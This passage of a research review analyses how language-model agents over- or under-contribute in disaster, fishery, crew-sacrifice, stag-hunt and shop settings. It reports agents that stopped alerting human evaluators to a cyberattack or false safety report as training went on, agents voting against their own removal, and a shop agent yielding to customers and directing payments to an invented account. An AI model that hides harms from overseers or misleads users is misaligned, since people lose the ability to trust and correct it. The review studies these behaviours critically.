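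Arithmetic errors cannot explain the zero-risk payments either, because the size of the pool doesn't matter when there is no risk. They might explain some payments into a full pool, though three of the models mostly stopped in time, which shows that the total can be worked out from the history. Grok 4.20's play looks more like repetition than miscounting. With scripted partners, it opened with a payment of 4 in about half of its games and then made the same payment in nearly every round. Its opening payment, made before there was anything to add up, explained 74% of the variation in its total payments. One rewording of the same rules cut its average payment from 35 units to 21.

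Post-training remains a possible cause, since Huynh and colleagues had no versions of these models from before post-training. The closest comparison is the volunteer's dilemma that Liu and colleagues ran with smaller open models. In this game, one volunteer secures the full benefit for everyone, and any extra volunteers bear the cost without adding to the benefit. When volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit, base models volunteered 80.6% of the time and fully post-trained ones 46.0%. When it cost seven eighths, the rates were 70.2% and 33.8%. Post-training therefore made the models much less likely to volunteer and only slightly more sensitive to the cost.

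In single public goods decisions with no history, models contributed 8.6 percentage points more after the final stage of training than after the stage before it. This difference disappeared in repeated play. Post-training could therefore produce a disposition to give that appears only in some settings, but these results give little reason to expect it in a ten-round game.

Word choice may matter more than the payoffs or the framing suggest. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, three larger models always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when the moves were named Cooperate and Defect. They cooperated between 36% and 52% of the time when the moves were named Circle and Square and the rest of the prompt was also neutral. The neutral prompt in the disaster game removed the climate and the disaster but still asked each player for a "contribution".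 Asking only for a number would test whether that word prompts the payment.

### When paying extra protects the group

A group of identical copies never has to cope with an unreliable member, so Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games with two different models in each group. Some of the overpayment turned out to be useful in these games.

If one copy of Qwen3-235B joins five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and each contributes its usual amount, the pool ends at 5 × 20 + 18 = 118, which is 2 short of the target. These groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 contribute about 21 units each, roughly one more than Gemini, which is enough to cover the gap. Five of them with one copy of Qwen3-235B succeeded in all 30 games. At 90% risk, the group with Claude Haiku kept an average of 114 units in total despite contributing more, while the group with Gemini kept 55.

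Grok 4.20 provides much more insurance at a much higher price. Five copies of Qwen3-235B that pay 18 each leave a gap of 30 units, and a single copy of Grok 4.20 closed it in 25 of 30 games. The value of the rescue depends on the risk:

| Average total kept by the group | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six copies of Qwen3-235B | 117 | 13 |
| Five copies of Qwen3-235B and one of Grok 4.20 | 117 | 76 |

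At 90% risk, Grok 4.20's payments were not over-sacrifice, because the group gained far more than Grok lost. At 10% risk, the group gained nothing, and Grok's copy ended up poorer than the others. But Grok also pays heavily at zero risk, so there is no sign that it overpays to insure anyone.

Heavy payers also let others pay less. In a group with five copies of Grok 4.20, a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna paid 10.5 units, compared with about 19 when grouped with five copies of another model. At 90% risk, it kept 30.6 units on average while each copy of Grok kept 5.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also paid less when grouped with Grok, but mainly because they stopped once the pool was full, which took nothing from the other players. Luna held back mostly before the pool was full.

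### Which habits would spread

Developers might respond to results like these by keeping the agents that earn the most. Within a single group, that rule rewards whoever pays least. Players in the same game share one pool and one lottery, so their expected payoffs differ only because of what they paid. A player that saves 2 units has a higher expected payoff than the others, even if this makes the group miss the target.

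Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy others that earned more. In a population of six, or one group, Qwen3-235B became the most common model at all three risk levels they examined. At 90% risk, the models chosen this way would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

In a population of 30 that forms new groups at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over almost completely at 50% and 90% risk, and its groups got the best possible result. In a single group, a copy of Qwen3-235B competes only with players that its own shortfall has hurt. In a larger population, it also competes with players in groups that succeeded, and as its copies spread, they meet more often and fail together. The winner changed once the population reached seven or eight.

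These results are calculated from measured payoffs, and they depend on which models are available and how strongly agents favour higher earners. Grok 4.20 disappeared in nearly every version. At 10% risk, Qwen3-235B won at both population sizes, and its groups kept about 19.5 units per player. No choice among these five models could have raised that figure close to 36, because none of them kept its money when the risk was low.

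## Shared fisheries: harvesting too little, and voting on who must leave

Unlike money that a player holds back in the disaster game, fish that agents leave in a lake multiply, so holding back can feed the group later. But the fish population hardly grows when the lake is nearly full, so agents that leave too many fish go hungry without benefiting the group.

### Why half a lake yields the most

Many simulated fisheries use logistic growth. If *x* fish remain after a round's catch, in a lake that holds at most *K*, the number of fish added before the next round is

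*r* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

The growth rate *r* is the share by which a very small stock would grow in one round. A small stock adds few fish because few are breeding, and a large one adds few because the lake is running out of room. Growth peaks when *x* is half of *K*, and the stock then adds *rK*/4 fish per round. A group can catch that many every round without shrinking the stock, while any larger steady catch eventually empties the lake. Fisheries scientists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield.

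Suppose ten agents share a lake that holds 300 fish and has a growth rate of 0.6. Each agent needs 4 fish a round, so the group needs 40.

| Fish left after the catch | Fish added, and so the steady catch | Catch per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 4 |
| 150 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 4 |
| 250 | 25 | 2.5 |

A group that leaves 50 fish and a group that leaves 250 each catch 25. Each agent is 1.5 fish short every round, so an agent with 12 fish saved starves in the ninth.

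Leaving too many fish is much easier to correct than leaving too few. The 250 fish grow to 275 by the next round, so the group could take 125 that round and 45 in every round after. The group that left only 50 would have to stop fishing for three rounds before it could catch 45. Agents that starve while 250 fish remain could have saved themselves at any time by fishing more.

The right amount of restraint depends on how fast the fish multiply. With a growth rate of 0.2, the best steady catch is 15 of the 165 fish in the lake at the start of each round, or one in eleven. Agents that took one in eleven from the faster-growing lake would end up in the bottom row of the table, leaving 250 fish and catching 25 each round. The best share in the faster-growing lake is three in thirteen, but taking that share from the slower-growing lake would shrink its stock by more than 7% a round until it was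 empty.

A rule that sets how many fish to leave works in both lakes, because leaving 150 gives the largest steady catch at either growth rate. According to *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets*, something similar holds across a wide range of population models. When conditions vary at random, a target for the remaining stock gives a better long-run harvest than a target for the catch.

Catching less than the maximum can be sensible, especially when nobody knows the growth rate exactly. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* notes that the maximum now serves more as a limit than a goal. How much the group needs also matters. If each agent in the example needed only 2 fish, the group could leave 250 and still have enough to eat.

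### Altruistic and selfish norms in two lakes

Gupta and colleagues ran a fishery of this kind with ten language-model agents, using growth rates of 0.2 and 0.6. The agents had to work out from their results how fishing affected the lake. Each round, an agent chose an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch rose with its effort and the number of fish. It then ate a fixed amount, saved the rest, and starved once its savings fell below zero. Agents could see how others were doing, fine one another and vote on a rule for the group.

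Each agent started with a one-line norm in its prompt. An altruistic agent might get "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one "Take as much as you can before others do". The researchers tested seven models in altruistic, selfish and mixed groups, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each combination.

They had first tried the fishery with simple programs instead of language models. Altruistic programs outlasted selfish ones when fish grew slowly, but selfish programs lasted longer when fish grew quickly, because the altruistic ones caught too little to live on. The two kinds of program also differed in how readily they fined others, so their catches may not fully explain how long each kind lasted.

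Language models followed this pattern only in part. Among the larger models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did better in the slow-growing lake when they started out altruistic. Smaller models collapsed early in that lake whatever their norms. In the fast-growing lake, smaller models often did better when they started out selfish, and some of their altruistic groups starved.

Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the 50-round limit in the lake where the fish stock grew quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds there, largely regardless of the norm they started with. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a cautious or altruistic leaning in the models themselves.

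The group rules that agents proposed partly support this reading. In one example, GPT-4o agents had lowered the recommended effort from 1.0 to "0.6 or lower" by round 30, and they kept it there. DeepSeek-R1 agents also dropped to 0.6, but by round 40 they were proposing a range of 0.6 to 0.65, along with a common pool to keep everyone alive. An upper limit only prevents agents from fishing too much, whereas a range can also prevent them from fishing too little.

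The researchers also point to the lower catches of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o in later rounds. But low catches are consistent with a depleted lake as well as a well-stocked one, as the two 25-fish rows in the table show, and overfishing was common early in the runs. Showing that restraint killed these agents would require evidence that the lake still held plenty of fish when they starved.

The statistical evidence is also weak. In the fast-growing lake, the mix of starting norms explained about 2% of the variation in survival time, and a test found no sign that norms affected some models differently from others (*p* = 0.45, well above the usual 0.05 threshold). The claim that selfish starts helped smaller models in particular therefore rests on averages of ten runs each. In the slow-growing lake, the same test did find evidence that the effect of norms differed between models (*p* = 0.012),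 but norms had no clear effect across all models together (*p* = 0.11).

Since the altruism came from the prompt, these starvation cases are not evidence that training makes agents too restrained. The plateau near 30 rounds is more suggestive because it hardly depended on the prompt's norm, but the experiment did not test versions of the models without post-training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

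### Starving beside a full lake

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a simulated fishery to study how agents govern themselves, and tested mostly newer models in it. The fishery extends GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource. Overuse is the usual problem in GovSim, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups fail to preserve the resource.

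In the new version, GovSim-SelfGovern, five copies of one model fish for up to 12 rounds in a lake that starts with 100 fish. Each agent needs 7 fish a round and starves if its catch and savings can't cover that. The remaining fish double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity, so the largest sustainable catch is again half of a full lake.

In some runs, agents can also propose laws, written as short computer programs, and a law takes effect if a majority approves it. Laws can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the fishery. Rehm tested eight models in three regimes. Capacity stays at 100 in the abundant regime and falls to 65 in the tight one and 56 in the fatal one. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves.

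| Regime | Best steady catch at final capacity | Need of five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage is based on 40 runs. Laws seem to help in the abundant regime, but the gain could be due to chance, since its *p*-value rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons.

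In the abundant lake without laws, two models failed every run, for opposite reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round, and its runs lasted fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never caught more than half of a full lake, so the stock always grew back to 100. Agents still starved in all five of its runs, and an average of only 1.6 out of five survived to the end. The average was still 1.6 when these agents could pass laws.

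Groups could survive without taking the maximum. Groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents caught exactly 70% of the best steady catch, or 35 fish, which is what five agents need, and none starved. Of the 40 runs without laws in the abundant regime, 11 failed before the end of round 12. Another eight lasted but lost at least one member to starvation, and five of those eight used Mistral Large 3.

Unused capacity alone does not prove that agents held back. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents, each with one job, chose between two servers. One had room for six jobs and the other for two. When copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure, all nine chose it in each of 24 trials. Six jobs finished each time and the smaller server went unused, although every agent was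 trying to get its own job done.

Crowding of this kind cannot explain starvation at a single lake with plenty of fish. Mistral Large 3's agents starved needlessly there, but self-denial may not have been the cause. They may have misjudged how much they needed, or some may have taken too much of a catch that was enough for everyone. Their catches were the most unequal of any model's at that lake, though early deaths could have caused this inequality as well as resulted from it.

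### Food for four

The agents in the abundant lake could have eaten more without harming anyone. Rehm designed the fatal regime, by contrast, so that fishing alone cannot keep all five alive. At a capacity of 56, the lake yields 28 fish a round, enough for four agents at 7 each. If all five eat, they take 35 and leave 21, which double to 42. They then take another 35 and leave 7, which double to 14, so the third round has food for only two. As in the story of the crew short of air, one agent's departure could save the others.

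Agents often proposed removals but rarely approved them. In the fatal regime, 147 of the 631 proposed laws could remove an agent, and five of them passed. For 118 of the 147, the ballot showed which agents the law would remove immediately, and only two of those laws passed. Agents that a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time, and agents it would spare voted for it 18% of the time. Only the spared agents' refusals count as restraint, because agents that vote against their own removal are protecting themselves.

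Voters had good reason to reject many of the 118 proposals. Of these, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake could feed four. The only one of those 91 to pass removed four of the five agents, including the one that proposed it. The run counts as a success because no agent starved, but only one agent was still fishing at the end.

Most groups in the fatal regime still failed when one agent could enact laws without a majority, so the vote was not the only obstacle. That agent passed every removal it proposed, but the success rate rose from 2.5% to only 15.0%, an increase that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

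To test what voters object to, Rehm took a conservation law from one of the games and replayed the vote. The law limits catches when the stock is low and removes any agent that can't meet its needs. One version took effect immediately, and the ballot named the agent it would remove. Another took effect only if the stock fell to 10 fish, so the ballot named nobody. Models approved the immediate version on 8% of ballots and the deferred one on 55%. These are shares of individual votes, not of laws passed. Models differed widely, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate version on all 60 ballots and approved the deferred version on all 60.

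Most voters understood that the deferred law could remove someone. When the ballot included a one-sentence summary, two thirds of voters mentioned the removal in explaining their vote, and 80% did when they saw the program itself.

A follow-up tested the effects of the timing and the name separately. When removal was immediate, hiding the name raised approval only from 9% to 15%. Deferring the unnamed removal raised it to 55%. Adding a name to the deferred removal lowered approval from 54% to 15% when the name was the voter's own, but only from 56% to 51% when it was someone else's.

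A removal that waits for the stock to fall to 10 comes too late to help. Even a single remaining agent would take 7 fish, leaving 3, which would grow to only 6 by the next round. Voters might still reasonably prefer the deferred law because it may never remove anyone. In the games, groups enacted 66 laws that deferred removal, and the run later lost a member to removal in only 24 cases.

In the fatal regime, early removal was associated with success. All seven runs that began removing members in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six in which the first removal came in the seventh round or later. These numbers are small, and groups that act early may also be better run in other ways.

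### When agents accept their own removal

Rehm also asked models, in single questions with no game history, to vote on a law that would remove one named agent. With no further framing, agents approved their own removal on 4% of ballots in the abundant regime, 8% in the tight one and 34% in the fatal one, where their departure would save others.

The approval rate in the fatal regime ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on the note at the start of the prompt. It was lowest after a note instructing agents to put their own survival above any collective claim, and highest after one that praised hard choices for the group and promised that communal survival would reward self-sacrifice. Rehm describes this as the effect of a single sentence of framing, but each note is four sentences long and nearly gives the answer. Rehm treats the second note's effect as an upper bound on what framing can do. The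 range shows how easily a prompt can steer these votes, but it is weak evidence of any disposition from training.

Approving one's own removal is useful in the fatal regime, where it lets the other four agents live. In the abundant regime it would save nobody, and the note about duty barely raised approval there. The tight regime is less clear. Agents were told in the prompt that all five could survive if they adjusted their catches as the lake shrank. Rehm's totals imply that agents given the note about duty approved their own removal on at least half of the ballots in that regime. Leaving would be over-sacrifice if the group could make the adjustment, but only 5% of groups managed this in the actual game, so an agent that doubted the others would do so had some reason to leave.

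Procedural rules reduced support for removing another agent more than the prospect of harm did. Approval fell by 10 percentage points when voters were told that the agent would not survive, and by 28 points when they were told that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning. The law on the ballot met neither condition, so voters who rejected it were following the rules they had just read, even when saving four lives depended on breaking them.

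### A reserve in place of a sacrifice

In another variant of the fatal regime, groups started with 100 units in a common treasury, which agents could distribute by passing laws. At its lowest capacity, the lake yields 7 fewer fish a round than five agents need. The shortfall over 12 rounds is 84, so the treasury could cover it. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and laws that could remove members fell from 23% of proposals to 6%.

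Letting agents reason at length before they proposed laws and voted also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups removed members, whereas ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five. In the 15 extended-reasoning runs where anyone reached the end, an average of 2.2 agents remained, although the lake could have fed four. Some of these groups had also lost members to starvation, but the gap suggests that agents removed more members than they needed to, or acted after the stock had already fallen.

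Extended reasoning made votes fit the situation better. In the single-question test, it raised approval of removal by 14 points in the fatal regime and lowered it by 2 in the abundant one, across the five models that allowed a matched comparison. Some of the refusals to remove anyone in the games may therefore have come from models voting without working through the consequences.

Ejecting a member who takes too much can also be a poor remedy. *Restitution Over Deterrence* examines fisheries with a greedy outsider, where the stock falls to zero within two or three rounds without intervention. A majority vote that immediately returned the outsider's catch to the lake worked better than ejecting the outsider.

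Most groups failed even with a treasury. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 each succeeded in three of five, but the other five models never did. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the treasury, and they had to limit their catch to what the lake could replace. A group that kept taking 35 fish a round from the shrunken lake would run out in the third round, even with all 100 units still in the treasury.

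## A crew short of air: self-sacrifice under a group reward

The fishing agents seldom voted a member out, even when one departure would have let the others live. Zarov and colleagues gave a similar problem to Avalon-M1-Mini, a model they had trained in groups and rewarded only for the group's results. In these tests, needless sacrifice became rarer as training went on, although such training might be expected to make agents too ready to give themselves up. The worst outcomes came at the end of training, when too few agents left the group.

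### One reward for up to nine agents

In most training runs, one copy of the model acts as the chief executive of an organisation and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. The copies differ only in their roles and in what they have read. They share files and a message board, and each can read everything the others have written, including their reasoning. A deadline makes it worthwhile to divide the work.

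For most tasks, the learning algorithm compares 16 attempts. It adds up all the agents' rewards in each attempt and compares that total with the average across the attempts. If the total is above average, the algorithm makes everything the agents wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and if it is below average, the algorithm makes it less likely. Each agent is therefore trained to raise the group's total reward, which corresponds to α = 1 in the congestion games.

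Unlike some other training methods, the algorithm does not estimate what each agent contributed, so an agent that stood aside for no reason in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the one that did the work. If standing aside tends to lower the group's total reward, it will appear more often in poor attempts, and the habit should fade. But this can take many attempts, because a single number covers up to nine agents and sometimes millions of words.

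Useful restraint is hard to credit for the same reason. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking spot open. The next driver benefits without ever seeing the neighbour's choice, which makes it difficult to learn from that benefit that leaving the spot open was a good choice.

The agents did become more helpful at work. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60% over training. In one run, a specialist found that a teammate's betting model was missing from the shared files, asked how it was going and offered to help. Offers like this take little effort and serve the shared reward, so we can't infer from them how much an agent would give up for the others.

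### Who leaves, and when

In the sacrifice scenario, a crew of eight is underwater, waiting for a diving bell. Two must leave, and die, so that the other six can live. Eight copies of the model play the crew and discuss what to do on a message board.

The crew measures its gas in person-days, and anyone who delays leaving uses gas that the others will need. Suppose 48 person-days are left and the bell arrives after eight days. If two of the eight people leave at once, the remaining six have exactly enough. If all eight stay for three days, they use 24 person-days. The other 24 are enough for only four people over the last five days, so four must leave instead of two.

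Identical agents also have trouble settling who should go, as they did with the shared tool. If each one independently left with a probability of one quarter, exactly two would leave only 31% of the time. Too few would leave 37% of the time and too many 32%. A crew that acts over several days can make up for too few departures, with some loss, but it can't undo an extra departure.

Zarov and colleagues ran the scenario 30 times with each of ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200 of its reinforcement learning. The middle column of the table gives the best result for each measure, and these results come from different versions.

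| | Step 50 | Best result from step 150 on | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless departures per run | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Survivors, out of a possible six | 5.23 | 5.60 | 5.10 |
| Agents that left when the crew's lottery picked them | 61% | 77% | 68% |
| Runs in which the gas ran out | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

At step 50, there were about 22 needless departures in 30 runs, which is clear over-sacrifice. From step 150 on, the rate of needless departures stayed between 0.03 and 0.30 per run. The drop from step 50 to step 200 is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

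Compliance with the lottery was higher at step 200 than at step 50, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.57). If two agents each comply 68% of the time and decide independently, both will leave in fewer than half of the draws. When either stays, the crew has to find a volunteer or draw again. Some of the extra departures may occur because a volunteer steps in for an agent that then leaves after all.

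In the first nine versions, enough agents always left in time. In the two failed runs at step 200, nobody volunteered to replace the agents that declined to go. The lottery on the first day picked Dale and Ash. Dale offered to leave if the group agreed and asked the others to decide quickly, but they left the decision to Dale, and nobody made it. On the seventh day, when the gas had run out and seven agents were still aboard, Dale refused to leave because staying at least left a chance that the bell would come.

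By then Dale's refusal did the group no harm, since leaving could no longer save anyone. The harm came from the polite offer on the first day, which reopened a decision the lottery had already made. A binding lottery would have prevented this, but the crew would have had to force out unwilling members.

If nobody aboard survived, those two runs lost 12 people who could have lived, twice as many as all the needless departures at step 200. The two runs also account for the low average survival. The other 28 averaged about 5.5 survivors, close to the best result at any point in training.

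Two failures are too few to establish a trend. Two in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 22%, and two failures scattered at random among the 300 runs would land on the same version about one time in ten. Both occurred in the last version, as we would expect if the problem were growing, but only further training and more runs could confirm that.

The deaths are also fictional. A model playing a crew member loses nothing when its character dies, and it may follow the conventions of stories in which someone nobly stays behind. The prompt probably matters a great deal, as it did when the fishing agents voted on their own removal. The change between step 50 and step 150 is therefore better evidence than the level at either step. Further training altered how copies of this model handled the same story, but we can't infer from that how often working agents would give up something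 real.

### Caution in the stag hunt

The stag hunt is a game about trust in which each player hunts either a stag or a hare. A hare is a small but certain reward. A stag is worth more, but players catch it only if enough of them hunt it, and in the usual version those who try and fail get nothing. Nobody gains by deserting a successful hunt, so players have no reason to free-ride. A player has reason to choose hare only if it doubts that enough others will choose stag.

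In the version by Zarov and colleagues, eight agents play three rounds, a hare is worth 4 tokens, and catching the stag takes at least six hunters. Agents chose stag 98% of the time at first and 56% at step 200. The average number of successful hunts per game fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

The reasoning agents wrote before choosing became longer and more cautious. At step 180, an agent named Elm had just seen a hunt with four hunters fail. It noted that five others would have to join, called hare "the safe play" and left open a return to stag if a clear consensus formed. Explicit talk of self-interest did not increase.

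Caution alone does not fully explain the shift, however. Even at step 50, 84% of agents mentioned that hare was safe, and nearly all of them chose stag anyway. From step 150 on, 96% to 100% mentioned it. Agents had considered the safe option all along, and the biggest change was in how often they chose it.

These choices made sense for an agent that counted only its own tokens. If each of the other seven independently chooses stag with a probability of 56%, at least five of them will do so about a third of the time. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile on average only if each successful hunter gets about 12 tokens or more.

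An agent maximising the group's total should choose stag at the same odds, as long as a stag is worth more than 4 tokens. In 22% of cases, exactly five others are hunting, so the agent's choice makes the hunt succeed for all six and adds more than 20 tokens to the total. In 66% of cases, the hunt fails anyway and the agent gives up the 4 tokens it would have got from hare. The expected gain is therefore more than 4.4 tokens and the expected loss less than 2.7. Agents that had seen a hunt fail may have expected worse odds, and if the odds are bad enough, hare is better for the group too. Still, the results give no evidence that training agents on a group's total made them maximise it in a new game.

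An agent that chooses hare shows a kind of restraint by holding back from a joint effort, but nobody receives what it gives up. The group loses because its members expect too little of one another. At step 200 they still caught the stag in about half of all rounds. If each agent had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, they would have caught it in only about a quarter. Whole groups therefore seem to have hunted together or given up together, and a way to agree in advance might have prevented many of the failures.

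### Giving, fishing and fighting another team

Agents' contributions in the public goods game rose and fell over training, from 49% of their money at step 50 to 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. Groups at every stage gave generously at first, but from step 150 on, giving tended to collapse as the game went on. These groups lost by giving too little, and in 71% of runs nobody gave anything in the last round.

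When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. So the later agents could still cooperate, but they needed a reason to expect others to cooperate too. High contributions don't guarantee the highest total payoff, though, because punishing usually lowers both agents' payoffs.

In the commons game, agents shared a fishery and knew its sustainable quota. They asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times that amount at every stage, and the stock never collapsed. They held back by about the right amount, but they had an easier task than the earlier fishing agents, which had to work out a safe catch themselves.

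Another game divided eight agents into two teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, put them in a pool that benefited all eight, or spend them against the other team. At step 50, agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other team. That share fell to about 2% around step 150 and was 10% to 12% in the last versions. Spending less against the other team helps everyone, but the agents kept most of the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. The pool for all eight never received more than 1%.

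Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional with training. It lasted where agents could enforce it or benefited from it within the game, and it declined where it depended on trust. These results don't fit a simple shift toward selfishness or generosity, and even the conditional pattern did not develop steadily, as the partial recovery in the public goods game shows.

### Refusing without reporting

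Three further scenarios tested whether agents would do something harmful and whether they would tell a human about the problem. In one, they could override a human committee. In another, they played engineers under pressure to sign a false safety report for a product that could catch fire. In the third, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack.

| Scenario | Agents that did the harmful thing | Reported it at step 50 | Reported it at step 200 |
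|---|---|---|---|
| Override of a human committee | None | All runs | At most 7% of runs |
| False safety report | At most 1% | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | None | 77% of runs | No runs |

Refusal barely declined, but reporting nearly disappeared in two of the three scenarios. Among the engineers, reporting fell to 36–38% around step 170 and then recovered. The difference between the first and last versions could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

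Refusing keeps an agent from taking part in the harm, but it doesn't stop anyone else. An engineer who refuses to sign off on a dangerous product, for example, still hasn't warned the regulator. These agents held back from causing harm but didn't protect others from it, and a developer who measured only refusals would have seen no change.

For most of training, the agents still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the human evaluators in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, and in 70% at step 200. But after step 100, almost no agents alerted them.

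Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation. The deadline could also have contributed, because messaging an outsider takes time and earns the group no reward. But the engineers' reporting recovered late in training with no new reward for it, so the lack of reward can't be the whole explanation. The cyberattack test also changed near the end, when a different version of the model began playing the agents that applied the pressure, but reporting had almost vanished by then.

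### Which part of the training mattered

The group reward is only one of several possible causes of these changes. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. The earliest version tested in the sacrifice scenario had already completed 50 of the 200 reinforcement learning steps. The needless departures at step 50 could therefore come from the original text data, the fine-tuning examples or the first steps of group training.

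Training the same model alone on the same tasks and then running the same scenarios would help, but Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to do this. A related project, *s$^3$* (2026), points out the missing comparison and notes that Avalon-M1 does not separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. Its own experiments compare a team with a single agent that gets the same amount of reinforcement learning, and they include versions trained with only fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning. Similar controls in the crew scenario could show whether a group reward changes how readily agents sacrifice themselves, or whether any further training would have done the same.

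The increasing caution may also come from training on tasks such as growing a fund over a season of bets. For these tasks, the researchers replaced the usual comparison between attempts with one designed to make agents avoid risk. It ranks outcomes as a player who strongly dislikes large losses would, with a γ of about 0.74 on the disaster game's risk scale. If this risk aversion carried over to the stag hunt, agents would have become warier of the stag without any change in how they regarded one another. The researchers did not test this, but a training run without the risk-averse comparison would show whether it matters.

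Repeating each scenario 30 times shows fairly well how each version of the model behaves, but all ten versions come from a single training run. In the public goods results, group training would have seemed to make agents much more generous if the run had ended at step 100, and much less generous if it had ended at step 150. A second run from the same starting point might develop differently. Zarov and colleagues also used far less reinforcement learning than the leading laboratories do, and they expect that collective behaviour could change considerably with more.

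## Agents that give way: an office shop and a shared chat server

Two deployments in 2025 and 2026 involved real losses, unlike the crew's fictional ones. The agents controlled goods, money and software, and some of the people around them kept asking for more. Neither deployment had a control group, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved, so these cases can show what agents sometimes do but not how often they do it.

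### Selling below cost

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. Under its prompt, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

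The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and it let many others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

One discount gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of the customers. A discount that nearly everyone gets can turn ordinary sales into losses. An item that costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.50 earns 50 cents at full price but loses about 12 cents at 25% off. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Models in the disaster game similarly paid after correctly judging that paying was not worthwhile.

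Claudius's prompt gave it a goal. In the disaster game, stating a goal nearly stopped two models from paying when there was no risk, but nobody in that game was asking them for the money. The shop's customers could argue with Claudius and come back the next day. Each concession gave them a reason to ask again, much as the other agent learned to leave the missing report because its colleague always wrote it.

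Whether the concessions were over-sacrifice depends on how much the goods were worth to the people who got them. A discount moves money from the shop to the customer, which doesn't by itself change their combined gain. Suppose a cube costs the shop $80 and sells for $50. A buyer who values it at $100 gains $50 and the shop loses $30, so together they are $20 better off, as they would be at a price of $90. A buyer who values it at only $60 gains $10 and the shop still loses $30, so together they are $20 worse off. The fashion for cubes began with a light-hearted request, so some sales were probably wasteful in this way, but only the loss to the shop's funds is certain. If those funds had run out, the customers would also have lost the shop.

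Generosity is the obvious explanation for the discounts, but it doesn't account for some of the other mistakes. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests". Yet when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A considerate shopkeeper would have ordered the drink, since both sides would have gained. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. And it quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost, so it can't have been knowingly giving up a profit on them.

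### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's second phase, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It also had a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and received reports on a private channel. Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed Cash's approval and that no margin could fall below 50%.

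Some concessions became rarer after Cash arrived, but others took their place.

| Concession | Change after the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Claudius also asked Cash for permission to treat particular customers leniently. Cash approved 89% of these requests and denied more than 100. Some approvals were probably right, since a customer whose order never arrives should get a refund, but Cash approved too many requests to provide much discipline.

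A refund also costs more than a discount because it returns the whole price. If the average discount was a quarter of the price, the change would have saved money on discounts and refunds combined only if the shop had originally given more than ten discounts for every refund. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of the manager.

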